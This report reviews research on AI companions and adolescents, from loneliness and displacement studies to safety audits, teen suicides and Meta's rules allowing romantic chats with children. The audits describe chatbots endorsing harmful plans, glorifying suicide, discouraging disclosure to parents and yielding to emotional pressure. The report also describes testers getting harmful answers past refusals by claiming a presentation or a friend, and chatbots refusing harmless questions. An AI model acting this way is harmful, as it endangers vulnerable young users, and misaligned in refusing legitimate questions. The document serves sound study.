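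Displacement occurs when time or closeness with a machine replaces time or closeness with people. A girl who talks to an AI companion for an hour has displaced human company if she would otherwise have phoned her cousin, but not if she would have watched television. Lost closeness is harder to observe than lost time, because she may see her friends as often as before but stop telling them anything important.

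According to ASU News, teenage advisers to Thao Ha's team at Arizona State University said that some adolescents ask a chatbot to take their side after an argument with a partner, and that some ask it for homework help when they could have asked a classmate. Ha and her co-authors fear that young people will come to expect friends and partners to approve of them as constantly as chatbots do.

### Why lonely users prove little

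People who use AI companions could be lonelier than other people because companions make them lonely, or because lonely people seek out companions. An invented example illustrates how strong the second effect can be.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, that 30% of the lonely ones and 10% of the others use an AI companion, and that the companion has no effect on anybody. There are then 60 lonely users and 80 who aren't lonely, so 43% of users are lonely (60 of 140), compared with 16% of non-users (140 of 860). A survey would find users more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though using a companion hadn't made anyone lonelier.

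The AI companion could even have reduced loneliness. If 15 of the 60 users who were lonely at first stopped being lonely because of it, 32% of users would still be lonely, twice the rate among non-users.

Real surveys often find this kind of pattern. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among those who used AI daily. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, found that those who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A child whose home is frightening has an obvious reason to seek out a listener that never shouts, so this result fits the second explanation well. But a single survey can't rule out the first.

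### Character.AI users over a year

The most detailed survey of companion users is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It covered 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats, which contained more than 460,000 messages.

People who say they use a chatbot app for fun are often using it for company too. Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", and 93% of those who shared their chats had at least one companion-like conversation.

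Users who named companionship as their main reason for using the app scored about 0.48 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. But more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, so hours alone are a poor warning sign. People with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship, which fits the lonely-user explanation. If companions made up for missing friends, one would expect companionship use to weaken the link between a small social circle and low wellbeing, but the team found no sign that it did.

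Stanford University's institute for AI research headlined its account *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026). That may be true, but the participants were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether their loneliness got worse. By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the very lonely.

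In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford team surveyed a similar group of 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of the 439 (108) had stopped using chatbots. Among all 439, those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing.

The estimated effect through lost company is small. One standard deviation more of intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing:

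−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

By this route, then, a much heavier user would be only 0.02 standard deviations worse off.

Zhang's team presents this as evidence that companions displace people, but although the study lasted a year, the team asked participants about time with people only at the end, together with the later measures of chatbot use and wellbeing. The data therefore can't distinguish participants who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI from those who spent less time with friends because they were using it. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The most intensive users were also less likely to take the second survey, and the team's statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

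Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly reduce connection. If both results hold, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. The difference in results between the two measures is another reason for caution.

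*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, found even more mixed results. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they also became more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted loneliness.

### What happens when researchers assign the chatbot

Lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots, and randomised trials can avoid this problem if researchers randomise the factor they want to study. The best-known trial did so only in part. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

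The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that people who used a voice chatbot ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used a text one, at least at low levels of use. The revised abstract omits this finding, and Fang and colleagues now report no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

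The trial still found that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. This is a correlation like the others, because the trial didn't randomly assign how long people talked, though newspapers can easily mistake it for an experimental result. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better than not using one. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, far less than the hours a night that worry parents.

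De Freitas, who led the research on goodbyes, found a clearer benefit in an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). Companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with a person did. But according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he thinks chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, including young men in their teens and twenties, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

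Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested whether this kind of relief lasts. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know, another chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideally supportive friend, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

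Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it. This need not contradict De Freitas, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

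Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely when they can also give support. This is the closest thing to experimental support for Haidt's point about being needed, though the trial did not isolate that effect. A fellow first-year, unlike Sam, can also become someone to sit with in lectures. Li's co-author Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the year-long study with Folk, adds that students have plenty of people around them and that companions might do more for people who are truly isolated.

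Two other experiments found little effect in either direction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people felt about as dependent on chatbots after a period of friendly chats (2.66) as after a period of journaling (2.61).

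These results count against the idea that anyone who tries a companion becomes dependent on it. We can infer less from them about a teenager who went looking for a companion, designed its character and has talked to it every night since. A gambling study would have the same limitation if its participants had never wanted to gamble.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking a chatbot away from people who already use it avoids that difficulty. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, in the control group, one day. They blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this. The table shows how much the 14-day group changed relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

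| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 |

An effect of 0.10 is small. A randomly chosen person from the group that gave up AI would be less lonely than one from the other group 53% of the time. Mood and general wellbeing did not change, and 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks noticed little or no difference in their social lives. As in the social media trials, participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. They had also agreed beforehand to abstain for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to ChatGPT.

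These participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. About four in five had used AI socially at some time, but 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some participants said that during the fortnight they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. A chatbot can therefore displace human contact even when people use it mainly for practical help.

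Classroom research suggests something similar. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. They describe pupils who began taking their questions to AI instead of classmates, and quiet pupils who asked their teachers even less. If small exchanges like these matter for friendship, a rule that covers only companion apps would miss part of the displacement. But Zhao's team studied adults, and pupils at school are together for most of the day whatever software they use.

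### The evidence on minors

Nagata and colleagues call longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited". They conclude that distress leads to AI use more consistently than the reverse, but the longitudinal study of adolescents they cite for this predates ChatGPT.

In that study, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. They used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones. If M stands for anxiety and depression, D for dependence on AI, and 1 and 2 for the two surveys, the model is roughly

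D₂ = a·D₁ + b·M₁

M₂ = c·M₁ + d·D₁

Because the equations control for where each adolescent started, b shows whether distress predicts a rise in dependence, and d shows whether dependence predicts a rise in distress. Huang's team found that b was positive: distressed adolescents later became more dependent, especially if they used AI to escape their problems or to feel connected. The team could not distinguish d from zero. The share of adolescents classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24% in half a year.

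Huang and colleagues concluded that "excessive panic" about AI dependence was unnecessary. That was reasonable in 2022, when AI mostly meant voice assistants, simple chatbots and social robots, and few 13-year-olds are likely to have confided in these at length. Half a year is also a short time to detect harm that develops slowly. The team had expected dependence on AI to be harmless because AI is warm, steady and undemanding. Neugnot-Cerioli fears that much the same qualities will leave adolescents without practice at handling disagreement.

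Two analyses of Reddit posts from September 2026 better reflect how teenagers use companions now. Berkane and colleagues found that teenagers raised attachment and dependence more than any other risk, in 19% of their posts, compared with 16% of posts in parenting forums. So teenagers seem to worry about dependence roughly as often as parents do. The team drew on general forums for teenagers, where casual users and sceptics post alongside enthusiasts.

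The other analysis, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, was designed to find overreliance. Its search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts to recover. The posts describe schoolwork left undone and AI companions that had replaced people. They also describe finding comfort, trying out an identity, and rehearsing difficult conversations.

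Posts like these can show that an experience exists and how people explain it, which helps researchers write better survey questions, but not how common the experience is. A teenager who chats with a character for twenty minutes and then goes to football practice has little reason to write about it, and one who no longer needs a companion may have left the forum. Comparing the 27% of teenagers' posts that mention emotional support with the 19% that mention dependence also can't establish whether companions do more good than harm, since a single bad experience may outweigh many pleasant ones.

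### What young people gain

Some adolescents value a chatbot for the things that make the relationship one-way. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which teenagers expected a chatbot to be a good listener because it has no emotions, and to keep secrets because it is outside their social world. A boy who tells a chatbot that he might be gay takes a risk with his data, but he doesn't have to trust a classmate, and nobody at school will see him differently because of it.

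Ha and her co-authors accept that AI can help adolescents who are disabled or LGBTQIA+, who live in rural areas, or who can't easily see a counsellor. One of the teenagers they spoke to said it is "cheaper than a therapist". Without a chatbot, someone in that position may have no one to talk to, at least for now.

There is much better evidence for chatbots built to improve mental health than for companions. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39, and pooled 26 of them. The chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen user would be less distressed than a randomly chosen non-user about 60% of the time. The effect was 0.43 for depression and 0.37 for anxiety. These effects are larger than the pooled effects of cutting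 down on social media, though some comparison groups were only on a waiting list. The gains in life satisfaction were modest.

These results are not evidence that companions have the same effect. The chatbots in the trials had a defined task, such as teaching exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. The most reliable results came from chatbots that select stored answers, which people can check in advance. Feng and colleagues found the overall evidence inconclusive for chatbots that generate new text, as every modern companion does. The trials also measured symptoms, which could improve even as a user's friendships weakened.

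Therapeutic chatbots also differ from companions in purpose, because a therapeutic chatbot, like a therapist, has succeeded when its user no longer needs it. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, assesses the evidence for each separately. It describes the relief of symptoms by therapeutic chatbots as fairly well supported, and the benefits of companions as emerging or preliminary. It reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some groups of users, but says that nobody has measured how much of these effects companions cause across a population. Because the two kinds of evidence are separate, findings against companions don't count against a well-tested therapeutic chatbot.

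### The missing comparison

Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from their phones. The study will cover the right ages over a useful length of time. But if the adolescents choose how much they talk to chatbots, those who talk most may again be those who were already lonely.

A trial could avoid this by randomly assigning lonely 15-year-olds to an AI companion, to regular contact with another pupil, or to neither, and following them for a school year. The third group matters because some adolescents have nobody to confide in, and a companion might be worse for them than a friend but better than nothing. Researchers would need to measure loneliness, whom the pupils confide in and how they cope with a quarrel. An ethics committee might well refuse to let researchers give companions to lonely children. Researchers could then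 recruit adolescents who already use one, and offer a randomly chosen half a weekly activity with other people in place of the companion. The UBC trial made nearly the right comparison, but with university students and for only two weeks. No study has yet compared companion use with human contact among adolescents over months.

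## Self-harm, sexual content and the failure of safeguards

Much more is known about how chatbots reply to young people in crisis than about the effects of long companionship. Anyone with an account can test for dangerous answers, which can appear in a single evening, but researchers need months to find out whether a chatbot is replacing a teenager's friends. Public concern, however, stems more from the deaths of two boys than from any test.

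### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot discussed suicide with him extensively without encouraging him to speak to his family or a professional. His mother alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*, caused his death. Character.AI declined to comment on the suit but told Reuters that it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people and limits how they interact with children. The Reuters article appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

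Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. Torney told the Senate that Raine had started using ChatGPT for his education and gradually began confiding in it, including when he was in crisis. Zuromski and colleagues write that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Raine's parents allege in a lawsuit that it also coached him. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that ChatGPT had also given him links to expert help.

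By November 2025, at least four deaths of teenagers and two of young adults had been linked to long conversations with chatbots, according to Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm Lab's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The deaths and the conversations are established, but it has not been established whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Much of what the public knows comes from the families.

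A single case can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. If a chatbot talks about suicide with a 14-year-old for months and never urges him to tell anyone, its safeguards have failed, whatever part it played in his death. But in a hypothetical country where 50 adolescents die by suicide in a year and one adolescent in five confides in chatbots, about ten of the 50 would have confided in one even if chatbots had no effect. The number would probably be higher, because distressed adolescents are more likely to confide in chatbots.

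Deaths that a chatbot helped to prevent would not appear in any such count. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had kept them from attempting suicide. This figure relies on the students' own judgement, but so far there is no better evidence of either benefit or harm. The review found no study that followed young users over time to see whether chatbots raise or lower their risk.

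### Tests with invented teenagers

In an audit, a tester poses as a teenager in trouble and sends the same messages to many chatbots. The tester can then count failures without putting a child at risk.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse two bad ideas per teenager. The ten were ChatGPT, Gemini, the companions Replika and Nomi, two Character.AI characters playing therapists, and four chatbots marketed for therapeutic support. Nine supported a depressed 15-year-old's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to any human. Four supported a manic boy's wish to leave school, and three supported a 14-year-old's date with a 24-year-old teacher. Three also agreed when the girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", though they may not have detected that she meant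 suicide. Only one supported taking a knife to school, and none supported trying cocaine.

Clark reports 19 endorsements out of a possible 60, or 32%, although the paper's tables add up to 20. In those tables, Nomi endorsed five of the six ideas, Replika three, and ChatGPT and Gemini one each. Clark chose the chatbots, praised them during the conversations and pressed them for a clear answer, so the 32% does not estimate what an ordinary teenager would encounter.

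*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion platforms with ten general-purpose chatbots between March and July 2025. One researcher presented each with three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault, and drug or alcohol use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

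| Share of conversations | Companions | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific source of help | 11% | 73% |
| Top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

The empathy result is surprising, because companion makers sell warmth. Perhaps paediatricians look for something different from what a lonely user enjoys. All ten general-purpose chatbots had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

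The general-purpose chatbots did much worse when the tester set out to obtain harmful answers. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, concerned with mental health, eating disorders and drugs, for *Fake friend* (2025). When they repeated their prompts on a larger scale, 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful, and 47% of those led to a follow-up that encouraged further harmful behaviour, according to Education Week (2025). PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) adds that ChatGPT typically gave a warning before the dangerous detail.

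When ChatGPT refused, the researchers often got an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend. The 53% therefore measures how easily a persistent 13-year-old could have obtained harmful answers in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to a teenager who asks for comfort.

Common Sense Media tested Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp, using accounts registered to teenagers. Even when messages clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, only about one conversation in five triggered an appropriate crisis response, according to Torney's testimony. A general-purpose chatbot from a large company could therefore fail as badly as many AI companions.

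### Plain statements and hints

Chatbots have since become better at answering teenagers who openly say they want to die. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), written with Stanford psychiatrists, describes significant improvement in ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. The testers used teen accounts where these existed. The chatbots often replied appropriately in brief exchanges but missed warning signs that emerged gradually, including signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders.

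Zuromski and colleagues, who reviewed the wider research, similarly conclude that chatbots do best when the risk is obviously high or obviously low, and worse when a person only hints at it. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect signs of suicidal intent at least 20% of the time. Adolescents often speak indirectly, so testing a chatbot with only plain statements will make it look safer for them than it is. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which lets people in crisis text with a human, but they acknowledge that there is also insufficient evidence that such services reduce suicidal thoughts.

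The newest and largest audit, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness. It covered 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI model playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote the original scenarios. A second AI model judged each conversation against whichever of 22 safety criteria applied. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a hidden instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

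| Failure rate | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Response to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

A few lines of instructions prevented most of the failures on emotional dependence, which suggests that companies could reduce them with little effort. The same instructions did not reduce failures on indirect suicide risk. A chatbot won't follow its instructions about suicide if it doesn't recognise a hint that the user is at risk.

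A "failure" here can be a missed or late response as well as a harmful one, so these rates don't mean that chatbots gave dangerous advice half the time. They also don't show a decline since Clark's test, which used a different and much simpler measure. Mock and colleagues tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack protections that companies add to teenagers' accounts.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) avoided that last problem by testing the public versions between May and July 2026. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, had an AI model play six suicidal people, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief, playing down the danger or drawing the person away from other people.

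| Chatbot | Average harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

(Gemini's average follows from the average of 5.0 for the four general-purpose chatbots. The ranges in the last column cover different stages of the crisis and, in some rows, more than one chatbot.)

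The companion apps became more likely to glorify suicide or encourage the next step once the invented person moved from thoughts of suicide to a plan. Grok's results show that a general-purpose chatbot is not safer just because it isn't marketed as a companion. An OpenAI model did the counting, which might have favoured OpenAI's own GPT-5.5, but Claude did slightly better.

The averages combine teenagers with adults up to retirement age. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) also reports that Character.AI had announced a ban on minors in autumn 2025. Its results therefore matter for teenagers mainly if they get past the ban.

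### Why long conversations are harder

Torney attributes part of the problem to the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. He says that as a conversation grows, it pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. This can happen, but the software can resend the instructions with every message, so the limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The conversation so far also influences the next reply. If a devoted character has taken a girl's side for 200 messages, the most natural reply is to take her side again, even when she says she won't be going back to school. A short instruction to be careful is only one influence on that reply, alongside all the earlier messages.

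Warning signs can also appear days apart. A boy might mention on Monday that he isn't sleeping, on Wednesday that he has given away his guitar, and on Friday that his family will be better off soon. A filter that checks one message at a time may flag none of these. Common Sense Media calls such signs "missed breadcrumbs" and found that chatbots also lost track of them when a conversation turned to side issues.

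Safeguards can also fail when users push back against a refusal. Mock and colleagues tested this by copying a conversation at the point where the chatbot refused something, then continuing one copy with a teenager who accepted the refusal and another with a teenager who applied emotional pressure. Without the safety instruction, pressure raised failures on diagnosis, medication and drug use by 10 to 12 percentage points, and it did so in more than 80% of the chatbots. A chatbot trained to please its users may give in more readily than a human counsellor.

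Even if safeguards never weakened, longer conversations would still bring more failures. GPT-5.5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 48.3% of Liao's conversations. If every reply carried the same independent risk, a risk of about 3.2% per reply would be enough to produce that result over 20 replies:

1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁰ ≈ 0.48

But such a risk would produce only about 0.6 harmful replies per conversation (20 × 0.032), whereas the judge counted 2.1 harmful behaviours. One reply can contain several harmful behaviours, which may explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that failures cluster, either because some invented users were harder to handle or because one bad reply makes another more likely. The second possibility would be more worrying for a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night.

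### Meta's rules on romantic talk

Safeguards against sexual or romantic talk with minors can fail in the same ways, but at Meta the written rules permitted some of it. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a guide of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors on what Meta's chatbots could say. Under these rules, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

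Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the revised document.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, so the passages are hard to dismiss as a mistake. The articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes also give a possible motive. Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

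The document shows what Meta allowed its chatbots to do, but not how often they did it. Other evidence on frequency is limited. Robb and Mann counted the teenagers who had romantic or flirtatious exchanges with companions, but their figure doesn't show how many of these exchanges became sexual or who initiated them. There is also little research on how such exchanges affect adolescents, though few parents would wait for it before objecting to a product that plays the role of a child's lover.

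Chatbots can also fail to protect a child from an adult. When a Common Sense Media tester posing as a 14-year-old described a teacher's sexual advances, Meta AI kept asking questions and never suggested telling anyone. In Clark's test, when the boy said a teacher had asked him out, six of the ten chatbots did not suggest that he turn to an adult.

Meta made what it called "interim changes" later in August 2025. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta blocked talk of self-harm and romance and limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that the suspension also covered people who said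 they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the assistant that had responded poorly to crises the previous summer.

### Refusal, referral and a bridge to help

Most audits count a chatbot's response as a success if it declines to discuss suicide further and gives the number of a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States. The psychologist Jessica Schleider and Rob Morris, who runs the mental health organisation Koko, argue in *Debate* (2026) that this may protect companies from lawsuits without giving adolescents what they need. A refusal makes some users feel dismissed and less willing to seek help elsewhere. Many adolescents can't arrange therapy without their parents, and more than half of young Americans with mental health needs receive no support.

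Zuromski and colleagues interviewed adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using the crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some had found the suggestion distressing. Nobody has studied whether adolescents follow such referrals. Some chatbots have also refused to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is, which would frustrate a pupil writing an essay as well as one worried about a friend.

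Schleider and Morris want chatbots to direct teenagers to help rather than become therapists. When a teenager expresses hopelessness or panic, the chatbot would offer a short, structured exercise outside the conversation and, where necessary, refer the teenager to human care. These exercises, called single-session interventions, have fixed content that researchers have tested and often take about ten minutes.

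The exercises have a better record than open-ended chats with companions. In one randomised study, people who received an enhanced exercise were more than twice as likely to use crisis resources as those given only the standard referral, and their hopelessness fell further. In a large trial of adolescents with raised depressive symptoms, two online exercises reduced those symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive control activity.

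Schleider and Morris's proposal depends on a chatbot recognising that a teenager is in danger. None of the trials they describe began with that step, and chatbots failed at it in about half of Mock's conversations involving indirect suicide risk. Both also have an interest in the matter, because they helped to conduct some of the research they cite and Koko has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI. Still, a chatbot could offer an exercise to anyone who seems low without first deciding whether the person is suicidal, and a mistaken offer would do a teenager little harm.

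For an adolescent in immediate danger, a ten-minute exercise is not enough. Zuromski and colleagues suggest studying a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor instead of giving out a phone number. Two apps used in schools, Alongside and Sonar, already do something similar. In tests described in Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), both got a trained person on the phone with the invented pupil's guardian within 15 minutes. The institute that ran the tests is partly funded by makers of technologies it evaluates.

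Calling a guardian could save a life, but the possibility of such a call may also stop some adolescents from speaking. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear their parents will find out if they tell a professional. If a parent is the source of the danger, the call could make matters worse, so the caller would need another adult to contact.

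## Keeping minors off AI companions: age limits, age checks and the burden of proof

Some critics think safeguards fail too often to rely on and want to keep minors off AI companions altogether. Haidt asks parents to enforce this at home, and a bill before the US Senate would make it law. Nobody has followed adolescents long enough to know what years of companion use do to them, so the case for a ban depends partly on who should bear the risk of being wrong.

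### How much proof a ban needs

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge social media by the standard of a civil trial, "the preponderance of the evidence". They explain this standard suits disputes in which neither kind of mistake is much worse than the other. But they argue that wrongly allowing social media would do far more harm than wrongly delaying it. If so, they could ask for less proof than a civil court does.

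A simple calculation shows how the costs determine the standard. Let p be the probability that a product does minors more harm than good, H the loss from allowing it if it does, and C the loss from banning it if it doesn't. A ban is the better bet when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly allowing the product and wrongly banning it would cause equal losses, a ban requires a probability above 50% that the product is harmful, as in a civil trial. If wrongly allowing it would cause nine times the loss, a probability above 10% is enough.

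In a civil trial, the plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so a jury that can't decide must find for the defendant. Haidt's rule for companions, "harmful until demonstrated to be safe", puts the burden on the makers, so a jury that couldn't decide would keep the product away from children. The evidence on companions and adolescents is so thin that who carries the burden may by itself decide the outcome.

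Makers could supply some of the proof. To rule out a rise in depression of 0.1 standard deviations over a school year, a trial would need about 1,600 adolescents in each of two groups by the usual formula, fewer in total than the 4,500 pupils the Bradford trial plans to recruit. But no feasible trial could rule out a small increase in suicides. If 3,000 users went a year without a suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would be catastrophic. Taken literally, Haidt's rule would therefore ban companions permanently. To make it workable, regulators would have to name the harms that makers must test for before release and leave the rarest ones to monitoring afterwards, as they do with drugs.

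### What waiting would cost

Haidt and Rausch say that the downside of waiting for social media is "not very large", partly because children have other ways to communicate and many would like to wait if everyone did. In a survey they ran with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never been created, compared with 15% for YouTube. In a British survey they cite, 55% of those aged 16 to 24 said life would be better if under-16s were banned from social media, and 22% said it would be worse.

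People find it hard to leave TikTok because their friends use it. Companions don't have this effect, so these answers are weak evidence about them. It also means that most teenagers would lose less by waiting until they are older to use a companion than by waiting to use social media.

Age limits would mainly disadvantage a minority of young people. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health's figures imply that about 8% of the young people they surveyed, some as old as 24, had turned to AI for their mental health because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary that strongly favours protecting minors, says that people with social anxiety or autism can also use companions to practise conversation, but warns that this kind of relief may make it harder to return to human relationships.

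How much these young people would lose depends on what the law bans and the age limit it sets. Most of those who used AI for their mental health used tools that weren't designed for it, so if a law covered only apps such as Character.AI, many of them could still use ChatGPT. Haidt and Rausch based their estimate of the loss on a wait until 16, but the bill in the Senate would make a 13-year-old wait five years, until 18.

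Wrongly allowing companions may also do less total harm than wrongly allowing social media, at least for now. Nearly every teenager uses social media, while only about 1% of the young people surveyed by McBain and colleagues asked chatbots for emotional advice every day or almost every day. The harm to someone in that small group could still be severe, and a legislature that changed its mind three years later could not undo what had happened to a 13-year-old in the meantime. The precautionary argument therefore still applies to companions, but it is weaker than it would be if a ban harmed nobody and everybody were at risk.

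### The charge of moral panic

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in August 2026, calls the rush to restrict chatbots a familiar reflex and urges policymakers to avoid "moral panic", meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger. Ambrose opposes bans and age checks and advises legislators not to treat heavy use as addiction. But Ambrose accepts that children's suicides and other recent events show a "clear need" for effective rules, so the disagreement is mainly about which rules would work.

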